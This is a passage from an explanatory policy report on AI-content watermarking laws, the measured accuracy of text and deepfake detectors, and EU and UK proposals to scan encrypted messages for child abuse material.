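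The testing rules leave much of the judgement about feasibility to the companies. Until the Commission's AI Office or another recognised body endorses benchmarks, a provider can choose its own test texts and images, how heavily to edit them, and the threshold at which its detector reports a mark. Two providers could therefore both report low error rates that can't be compared. Providers can invite outside experts to test their systems but don't have to. Authorities can review the results, but the code sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate.

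### The 2026 rollout

The European and Californian duties both began on 2 August 2026. California's SB 942 was due to start on 1 January, but AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, delayed it (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). According to LexBlog, the delay was meant to align the law with the AI Act. State Senator Josh Becker also worked with EU lawmakers on the rules (Maxwell, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, 2026). In Europe, providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market.

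Roughly 190 organisations have signed the EU code, but that total does not show how many systems mark their output. Companies that do not run a generative model can also sign, because the code's second part covers organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts.

The clearest change was in text. In September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies using invisible watermarks, Google, Meta and Amazon, and only Google's covered text. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but decided not to release it, saying that even a low false positive rate was a concern, that people could easily remove the mark, and that it could stigmatise non-native speakers who had good reasons to use AI. Commercial risk may also have mattered, since 30% of users in one survey said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

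Anthropic introduced a text watermark to comply with Article 50. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, the watermark applies to models launched in the EU after 2 August, wherever in the world people use them. Anthropic also signs the metadata of generated files. When Axios compared the two companies, OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio.

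Anthropic warns that the mark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Some of these uses may fall under the AI Act's exemption for assistive editing, but a detector will still detect the mark. This partly supports OpenAI's worry about non-native speakers, since a letter that someone writes in Spanish and has Claude translate may look machine-written.

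California's rollout was less settled. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) lists the duties that began on 2 August, which then applied to services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Gonzalez reported on 18 August that required tools were missing (*California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, 2026). SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, revised the rules on detection and provenance and abolished the one-million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The duties now apply to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, including companies much smaller than those the 2024 law targeted.

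AB 853 had also extended the law to sites that let people download models. Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* explains that, from 1 January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. A site can check for a mark before it offers a model, but users can trivially remove every watermark for open models that Fábrega and colleagues know of.

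### Does marking harm writing?

A text watermark influences which words a model produces. One of the 2023 European Parliament briefings warned that this makes the writing worse by restricting vocabulary. The concern is reasonable for some designs, such as the green list, whose output ranked below unmarked text in the *SAMark* comparison.

The evidence does not support the objection that watermarking generally reduces quality. Puccetti finds no significant loss of quality from the methods he reviewed. Google's live test with Gemini users is consistent with this, but it measured only whether people liked a chatbot's answers. A novelist or speechwriter might care about differences that thumbs-up ratings would miss. Google also tested only its own watermark, so the result does not show that Anthropic's is harmless, although Anthropic describes its mark as imperceptible.

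The objection is stronger for audio, though it has attracted less attention there. Serra and colleagues explain that a watermark always alters the sound. One system adds distortion similar to that of an MP3 file. Another scored well in listening tests, but careful listeners or measuring instruments could still detect the difference between marked recordings and the originals. A provider can reduce the distortion by weakening the watermark, but that makes it easier to erase.

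### Which claims were too strong?

Breton's claim overstated what watermarks could do for text. Providers who follow the code need not mark short passages, ordinary readers may have no access to the detector, and rewriting can remove the mark from longer texts. It would have been more accurate to say that watermarks can identify many long, lightly edited texts from providers that use them. That claim could still have supported a duty to mark AI text, but not a promise that the public could recognise it.

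The White House commitments have held up better because the companies promised less. The commitments covered the media in which watermarks work best and left the choice of method open. SB 942 was similarly limited in the media it covered, but its "permanent" standard was never realistic for either watermarks or signed metadata. A list of edits that a mark must survive would have given providers clearer guidance.

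Some of the objections were also too strong. Legislative staff in California reasonably said in 2024 that it was unclear how to watermark text, and the code's special treatment of text shows that the difficulty was real. But leaving text out of the law proved more cautious than necessary. The EU included text, and Anthropic responded with a watermark, a partial safeguard that also reaches users in California.

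Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem gives even less reason to abandon marking. Puccetti cites a 2025 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, which found that watermarks could in practice resist the attack Zhang and colleagues had developed. This finding weakens any argument that the theorem makes marking pointless, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself.

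## Can detectors identify AI-generated content well enough to base rules on them?

A watermark helps only if the provider added one and nobody has removed it. For other content, schools, publishers and courts often use AI-content detectors. The best commercial text detectors now rarely flag human-written English prose, and they catch nearly everything that a chatbot writes from an ordinary prompt. They are accurate enough to estimate how common AI writing is, or to pick out work for a closer look. But a flag does not prove that a particular person used AI, and detectors for images, audio and video have been less accurate.

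### How detectors work without a mark

The simplest text detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the text and calculates the probability it would have given each token. A common summary of the result is perplexity:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here each *p* is the probability the model assigns to a token, and *n* is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words. Plain or formulaic human writing often has low perplexity too, so these detectors can mistake it for AI text.

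*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes two other kinds of detector. Zero-shot detectors also use a language model's probabilities but make subtler comparisons, such as how differently two models rate the same text. Trained classifiers learn from large collections of text labelled as human or AI. Among commercial products, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much perplexity varies through a text, while Pangram is a classifier that doesn't use perplexity.

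Detectors for other media are mostly classifiers too. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested some of them, including audio detectors that analyse the raw sound wave and video detectors that compare frames over time. Most video detectors look for altered faces.

A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI detector offers no comparable evidence. An accused writer therefore gets a score but nothing to check it against.

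### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released a free tool for detecting AI-written text on 31 January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI advised against basing decisions mainly on the tool and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

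OpenAI also wrote that it is "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text". That is a reasonable claim about *all* such text, since nobody can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a list of prime numbers. But detectors may still be able to recognise an ordinary essay written by AI.

Detectors also did worse on paraphrased text. The review *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 test on answers to questions from 32 university courses. GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI's classifier missed 49%. After an automatic tool paraphrased the answers, GPTZero missed 95% and OpenAI's classifier missed 98%.

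The widely quoted 61% false positive rate for non-native speakers comes from Liang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of the American essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

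To find out why, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. This is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to limited vocabulary. It also means that students could make their own work look more human by having a chatbot rewrite it. Students who cheat could use the same method, since the detection rate for ChatGPT's own college admission essays fell from 100% to 13% when it rewrote them in literary language.

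Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a 2019 model. They warned against using detectors in education, especially on work by non-native speakers. That was sound advice for the detectors available then.

### Workado and the training-data problem

Workado sold its detector as 98% accurate, relying on a figure for academic text from the Norwegian students who built the underlying model. The students' results also showed that the model caught only about half of other AI text. They had trained it on equal numbers of human-written and ChatGPT-written research abstracts, but Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the detector also recognised text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. Workado had not adjusted the model, and the FTC alleges that the company never tested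 it on the marketing copy and other everyday text its customers submitted.

From September 2023 to August 2024, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use. On its website, the company presented false positives as a strength, saying the detector would flag human writing if it sounded robotic.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* adds that the company did not formally admit wrongdoing. The evidence must also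 be sufficiently timely, which CyberScoop takes to mean that Workado must keep retesting as new AI models appear.

The order sets no minimum accuracy. Workado could still sell a detector that misses half of all AI text, as long as it disclosed this. The order also doesn't restrict what a school or employer does with the scores.

Every trained detector learns whatever separates the human-made and AI-generated examples in its training data, which may include topic, length or style as well as authorship. Relying on those differences can lead to errors on unfamiliar material. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes "extremely confident in a wrong prediction" when a text was very different from its training data.

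Results have varied widely for a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's writing. When Chambers and Kelley ran it on about 60,000 Reddit posts, it flagged 1.7% of them, including 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When Park and colleagues ran a version of the same detector on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, it flagged 93%. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but neither figure could serve as the tool's general false positive rate.

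The manuscripts came from an academic English editing company that employs one of the researchers. This let the team compare each text before and after a human editor improved it, with the author and content unchanged. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. Across all 13 detectors, which were free, noncommercial tools, the rates on unedited manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%. The test used only human writing, so a detector that never flags anything would also score 0%.

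### Deepfakes from real circulation

Chandra and colleagues measured the same problem in other media. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possible fakes on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled each item as real or fake by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation, and excluded items it could not classify.

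The researchers first tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and measured each one's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detectors scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets used in their original publications but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new material, so most were close to guessing.

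Commercial detectors did better. The most accurate of the 22 tested reached 78% accuracy for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. Of the items the image detector flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. A rule could reasonably treat a flag from it as a strong warning, but not the lack of one as evidence that a picture is genuine.

Retraining made the open-source detectors considerably more accurate. After training on 60% of the collection, the best video detector reached 75% accuracy on the rest and the best audio detector 86%, close to the commercial products. Much of the commercial advantage may therefore come from more up-to-date training data. Background music still reduced the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%, and people who make deepfakes often add music.

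These figures probably understate how well detectors do on everyday material, because users tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves. But the audio result may be too high. When the source of a recording was unclear, the team labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours detectors of that kind.

The commercial versions date from December 2024, so they don't show what today's products can do. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites several other tests with similar results, including one in which leading detectors performed close to chance on images good enough to deceive people. That paper comes from the developer of a rival system, which has an interest in showing that existing detectors fall short.

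### Newer text detectors

Text detection has improved much more clearly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and on matching versions written by four AI models. The passages included news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. The study also ran the AI versions through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection.

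Epoch AI ran a second test in 2026 with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The models wrote one set of passages from a short prompt and another from five samples of an author's work with an instruction to imitate the style.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
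|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: human text wrongly flagged | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| 2025: AI text missed | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| 2025: AI text missed after "humanizer" | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
| 2026: human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2026: AI text missed, short prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 2026: AI text missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The 2025 ranges cover different kinds of writing and, for AI text, different models. The researchers chose the thresholds in the first two rows to suit each detector on these same passages, so those rows show each product at its best. With a middle threshold of 0.5 for every detector, Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

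Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should first decide how many false accusations it can accept and then compare how much AI text each detector misses. With a cap of 0.5% on false positives, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the AI passages, while Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed all of them, because its false positive rate fell below 0.7% only when it flagged nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed no more than 3%. A small change in the cap a rule sets could therefore make a good detector useless.

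The human passages in both tests were already public, and the companies don't disclose all their training data, so the detectors may have been trained on some of those passages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* avoids this problem by using private applications to an American master's programme. Among people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.3% and GPTZero for 0.8%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but Pangram had the lower error rate.

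This is the best evidence that detectors can avoid the bias Liang and colleagues found. It doesn't show that the bias has disappeared everywhere, because applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, and other detectors may still be biased.

### Where detection still fails

Detectors can now work on English prose of a few hundred words that a mainstream model wrote from an ordinary prompt, but old figures still circulate as if they described current products. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, calls the evidence of failure "substantial" and cites the 61% result without saying that it dates from 2023. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native speakers across six experiments.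 A university can't determine from such a median how the product it is about to buy will perform.

Very short texts are still harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. GPTZero also missed up to one in five AI-written restaurant reviews of that length, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages.

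Good results in English don't show that a detector works in other languages. The recent tests of commercial products covered English writing, and one free detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated.

Results also depend on how someone uses the model. In Epoch AI's test, imitating an author evaded detection most often in scientific writing, where the three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the AI passages. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. It wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

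The hardest cases are texts that a person wrote and AI edited. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a detector classified at least 97% of letters by human authors as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished the language. In August 2026, a detector flagged a Berkeley mathematics professor's opinion piece about falling standards as partly AI-assisted. She said she had used AI only to edit it, according to *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026). These flags are correct if a rule bans all use of AI, but they are false accusations if it allows help with language. A better detector won't help until the institution has decided which uses it permits.

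### What happened to rules that relied on detectors

Detectors were in wide use before there was good evidence that they worked. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used them regularly. Vanderbilt had already disabled the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. The university estimated that the tool could have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted in 2022. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Yale has also disabled Turnitin's detector and that the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to provide one.

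Washington State University used a detector for longer and cancelled its contract in February 2026. The software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500. Like Vanderbilt's estimate, this is an assumed 1% error rate multiplied by the number of papers, not a count of actual mistakes. The university's hearings are more informative. According to Token Runner, its hearing boards cleared the student in a third of AI cases from 2023 to 2025 because the detector's result was the only evidence.

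One such dispute went to court after Turnitin flagged an essay by a student at Adelphi University in New York as "100 per cent" AI-generated. Two other detectors classified the essay as entirely human, and the student denied using AI. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026) reports that a New York court annulled the finding against him in January 2026. The tests in which Pangram and GPTZero did well would not have helped Adelphi, because they did not include Turnitin. A rule that allows "AI detection software" in general would treat all these products as equally reliable.

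Like the universities that declined, the EU's code of practice is cautious about detectors, and it makes those that don't rely on a mark optional. But going without a detector also has drawbacks. The master's programme in the admissions study banned AI and made applicants sign a statement that they had not used it, but did not screen their essays. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written.

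Applicants still faced suspicion without screening. When the researchers asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, about a third of the ratings that leaned towards AI were for essays that GPTZero classified as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. Applicants who lose marks this way never learn that they were suspected, so they can't respond.

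## What did lawmakers assume about scanning encrypted messages, and what did assessments find?

The EU and the UK both drew up laws that could make companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, but they relied on different feasibility claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed mandatory scanning, citing figures that suggested existing tools were accurate enough. In 2023 the UK Parliament gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, the power to require scanning tools, but only those accredited as meeting a standard of accuracy. By December 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, and no tool appears to have gained British accreditation.

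### How scanning works

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message, such as WhatsApp or Signal, doesn't have the key, so neither it nor anyone who breaks into its servers can read the message. Software on those servers can't scan the message either.

Companies use hash matching to find images that investigators already know. The software computes a hash of each picture and checks it against a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images. The kind of hash used in signed provenance records would miss a resized copy, so many scanners use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when the picture looks the same. Accepting looser matches catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

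Hash matching can't find new images, and the list of hashes it relies on may contain mistakes. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026; CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse) summarises responses from companies and campaigners. One respondent pointed to wrong entries in shared databases, including a database of terrorist content. Others warned that attackers might be able to reconstruct pictures from their hashes.

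Finding new abuse images or grooming (an adult winning a child's trust to abuse them) requires a trained classifier, which may have to judge a person's age or the meaning of a conversation. Developers also struggle to get training data, because the law tightly restricts who can handle abuse images. Even a good classifier may miss crimes closely related to the one it was built to detect. One respondent told Ofcom that software built to detect sexual extortion might label a request for abuse images as harmless.

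To scan encrypted messages without giving the company the key, the software has to run on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. This is called client-side scanning. It may work less well on older phones with little memory.

Apple announced a form of client-side scanning in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, and Apple would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year, but this covered only accidental matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching algorithm and made unrelated pictures that produced the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

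### The case for and against

Supporters of scanning argue that encryption hides serious crimes against children and lets images of the abuse keep circulating. They also point out that victims have a right to privacy, which Ofcom says it may consider before ordering a company to scan. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior British intelligence specialists, made the technical case in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), writing that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. Two British charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, urged Ofcom to make accreditation a respected public mark to give developers a reason to build better tools.

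Opponents object to the errors, the security risks and the possibility of wider surveillance. Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of abuse, told Ofcom that its plans could create new cybersecurity risks and threaten access to encrypted services. Apple came to share the concern about surveillance, telling a child-safety campaign group in 2023 that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance because governments might want to search for other types.

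Drawing on a legal opinion by the barrister Matthew Ryder, Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) also argues that if only one service scanned messages, offenders would move to another, so Ofcom would probably have to order all of them to scan. The services might then remove end-to-end encryption for British users. Index on Censorship points out that Apple withdrew an encryption option for some iCloud data in the UK after a government demand for access. That shows a company may withdraw encryption in response to a legal order, but it is weaker evidence of what messaging services would do, because the case concerned stored data and a different law.

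Some opponents say that scanning encrypted messages is impossible. X told Ofcom that scanning for specific content "cannot be achieved without compromising end-to-end encryption". Another respondent cited a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, which called it "technically impossible" to detect such content reliably while maintaining privacy. Whether these claims are true depends on what counts as compromising encryption. Software on a phone can check a picture without weakening the encryption algorithm. But if the software reports the picture, someone other than the recipient learns what the message contained, which is what people use end-to-end encryption to prevent. A more accurate scanner would make fewer false reports, but it wouldn't settle this disagreement.

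### Section 121 and the promise of 2023

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom send a company a "Technology Notice". As Ofcom explains, a notice can require one of two things:

- The company must use accredited technology, meaning a product that Ofcom or its appointee has certified as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. For child sexual abuse material, this can cover private messages. For terrorism content, it can cover only public posts.
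- The company must use its "best endeavours" to develop or find technology that meets the standards. This option exists only for child sexual abuse material.

Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company and give it a chance to respond. Ofcom must also conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. If it wants to require an accredited product, it must also weigh the effects on privacy and free expression and consider whether less intrusive measures would work. The duty to use the product can last up to three years.

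The Act forbids Ofcom from recommending the scanning of private messages in its codes of practice, so Ofcom can't use the codes to avoid these steps. Ofcom tightened its general rules on abuse material in November 2026 (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026), but the restriction on its codes remains.

While the bill was before Parliament, Signal threatened to leave the UK, and WhatsApp said it would not weaken its encryption. On 6 September 2023 the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where technically feasible and where the technology had been accredited as detecting only child sexual abuse content. He said that if suitable technology did not exist, Ofcom could not require its use. The government denied that its policy had changed.

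The Act only partly supports his assurance. It lets Ofcom require a product only once that product has been accredited, so this half of the power works as a trigger clause. But Ofcom says the Act does not require it to consider technical feasibility. Ofcom has promised to do so in its guidance, which it must take into account but can also revise. It can use the best-endeavours option even if no product has been accredited, though it must consider how developed the technology is when it sets deadlines.

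The guidance also leaves some doubt about what feasibility means for an encrypted service. Responding to the consultation, the researchers Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn noted that Ofcom's draft linked technical feasibility to how a service is configured, and they asked for clearer guidance on encryption. A notice to use accredited technology also requires the company to make any changes needed for the technology to work effectively. The Act's explanatory notes say these changes must be proportionate, but that doesn't settle whether they could include weakening or removing encryption.

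### Ofcom's advice and the missing test

Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) on the accuracy standards ran from December 2024 to 10 March 2025. Ofcom proposed auditing each developer's evidence, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage. Ofcom or an outside assessor would then run competing products on the same material.

It then paid the consultancy PUBLIC to study how to run an accreditation scheme. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) drew on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents. It addressed whether Ofcom could set up the scheme, not whether anyone could safely scan encrypted messages. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applications per accreditation period and estimated the following costs:

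| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | £233,000–£1.8 million | £1.2 million–£9.3 million |
| Annual cost after that | £146,000–£628,000 | £340,000–£1.1 million |

Independent tests would need secure computers and a lawful supply of illegal images, which few organisations are allowed to handle. PUBLIC said that testing could make the scheme more robust but might also discourage developers from applying.

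When Ofcom advised the government on 8 May 2026, it recommended the audit alone. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now on legal, technical and cost grounds. This leaves a serious gap, because Ofcom itself acknowledges that even if developers had to use a specified set of test images, it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had run the tests honestly. An outside assessor could have solved that problem by running the tests.

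Cost alone is a weak reason to skip testing when the result could affect millions of people's private messages, though the legal difficulty was real. Ofcom may still ask for independent tests of whether a product works on a particular service before issuing a notice, but the guidance doesn't require them.

Ofcom also did not decide whether scanning encrypted messages is feasible. It took no view in 2024, and in 2026 it noted that "suitable technology may not currently exist" but said it did not yet need to decide. The standards measure accuracy in general, so a product could gain accreditation without anyone testing it on an encrypted service. Ofcom says it will consider feasibility when it has a particular service in mind. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British think tank, objected to this kind of delay. In February 2026 it urged Ofcom to consult technical experts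 on what is possible, instead of leaving crucial decisions to industry or until after a law has passed.

### What the standards require

The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026, following advice from Ofcom. Ofcom's May 2026 draft shows how the scheme would work, although ministers could change the wording.

The draft by Ofcom has 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Assessors would ask the developer questions about each objective. A robust and comprehensive answer would earn five points, one with notable limitations would earn one, and missing or misleading evidence would earn none. The assessors would convert the points into scores out of 100. To pass, a product would need at least:

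- 80 for the objective on performance metrics, which includes the false positive rate
- 40 for every other objective
- 60 for each principle and 60 overall.

These scores measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean that a product detects 80% of abuse images. The developer must measure the false positive rate and use the results to show that the product is suitable for its intended use. But the draft sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate, so it does not guarantee the technology Lord Parkinson had described, which detects *only* child sexual abuse content.

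The scoring could also hide a serious weakness. The objective covering resistance to deliberate attack has a minimum score of 40, which is low for a technique that offenders have good reason to defeat. If that objective had five questions, a developer could score exactly 40 and pass it with strong answers to two and no evidence on the other three. The developer would still need good enough answers elsewhere to reach 60 for robustness as a whole.

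Ofcom plans to accredit individual products, not general methods. Cyacomb, which makes matching software, had suggested that the Act might allow Ofcom to approve hash matching as a whole. Ofcom declined, partly because a general approval would not show that each developer had checked its own product's accuracy.

Accreditation could begin only after the standards were published. PUBLIC estimated that setting up a scheme would take six to 14 months and each application another four to nine. If the set-up began in September 2026, the first product would gain accreditation between July 2027 and August 2028.

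Ofcom says that if no product passes accreditation, probably no applicant's technology was accurate enough. But developers don't have to apply, and the developers PUBLIC interviewed said they would apply only if the commercial benefits justified the effort. Several respondents also told Ofcom that the best tools are those platforms build for themselves, and these platforms may see little reason to seek accreditation. An empty list of accredited products could therefore reflect a lack of applicants, and would not prove that scanning is infeasible.

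### The Commission's figures and a billion messages

The European Commission proposed its Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse in May 2022. Critics call it "Chat Control". Authorities could have ordered services, including encrypted ones, to detect known images, new images and grooming. The Commission's impact assessment cited three figures:

- PhotoDNA, a tool for matching known images, had an estimated false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion.
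- A classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, could find 80% of abuse images in a test collection, with 99.9% of its flags correct.
- A Microsoft tool for detecting grooming was 88% accurate.

All three figures came from people who had developed the tools, and each figure measures something different. Thorn's 99.9% is the share of flags that are correct, which depends on both the software and the proportion of scanned images that show abuse. If half of Thorn's test images showed abuse and the software detected 80% of those, 99.9% correct flags would imply a false positive rate of about 0.08%.

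Now apply the same classifier to a billion messages a day, each with one picture, and suppose that one in a million contains abuse material. The classifier would correctly flag 800 of the 1,000 abusive messages and wrongly flag about 800,000 innocent ones. Using the base-rate formula:

share of flags that are correct = (0.8 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.0008 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1%

The same tool's share of correct flags would fall from 99.9% to 0.1%. At one minute per flag, review would take almost 1,700 people working eight hours every day, and they would mostly be looking at innocent people's private pictures. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about a thousand times lower, or roughly one in 1.25 million. The original tool could still pass an audit standard that set no maximum false positive rate.

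Hash matching produces far fewer false matches in the same calculation. At one false match in 50 billion, a billion pictures a day would produce one about every 50 days. Even if the real rate were 1,000 times higher, the total would be only 20 a day. General claims about "scanning" therefore hide a large difference in error rates between matching known images and classifying new ones.

The real results would depend on how a service used the software. Many messages contain no picture, and a company could wait for several flags before reviewing an account, as Apple planned to do. But repeated flags are not always independent evidence, since a parent who sends ten similar photographs of a child on a beach could trigger the same error ten times.

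### Where the EU proposal stands

In its own assessment, published in April 2023, the European Parliament's research service found that tools for detecting known images were relatively accurate, but tools for detecting new images and grooming were less reliable. It also warned that scanning encrypted services would create security risks, and it expected the proposal's overall effectiveness to be limited. In November 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, limited detection orders to suspects and required a judge's approval for them.

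The Council, which represents the member states, took longer to agree. Its mandate of November 2025 dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who argued that the mandate would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

Negotiators have since provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The remaining dispute is mainly about who may be scanned. Meister (2026) published confidential negotiating documents in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. The Council wanted to let companies voluntarily scan all their users, while the Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects.

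The Parliament's approach would make a much larger share of flags correct because it raises the base rate. If one in 100 scanned messages contained abuse material, about 91% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct, up from 0.1%. But the approach would miss offenders whom nobody suspects yet, and supporters of general scanning particularly want to find them.

Companies may currently scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under an interim regulation that runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported its extension in July. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reported that a sixth round of talks on the permanent law ended in late September without agreement on private chats. In November, Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported that the Parliament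 was still insisting on targeted scanning with a judge's approval, and that its opponents were apparently discussing how to bypass its negotiating team.

Member states' representatives were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and the next talks were set for 8 December. The day before the representatives met, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter from nearly 600 security and privacy scientists. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, said the scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Scientists still objected after encrypted messages were excluded, because a classifier's error rate matters whether or not the messages it scans are encrypted.

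## Can a trained model be made to forget what the law says must be deleted?

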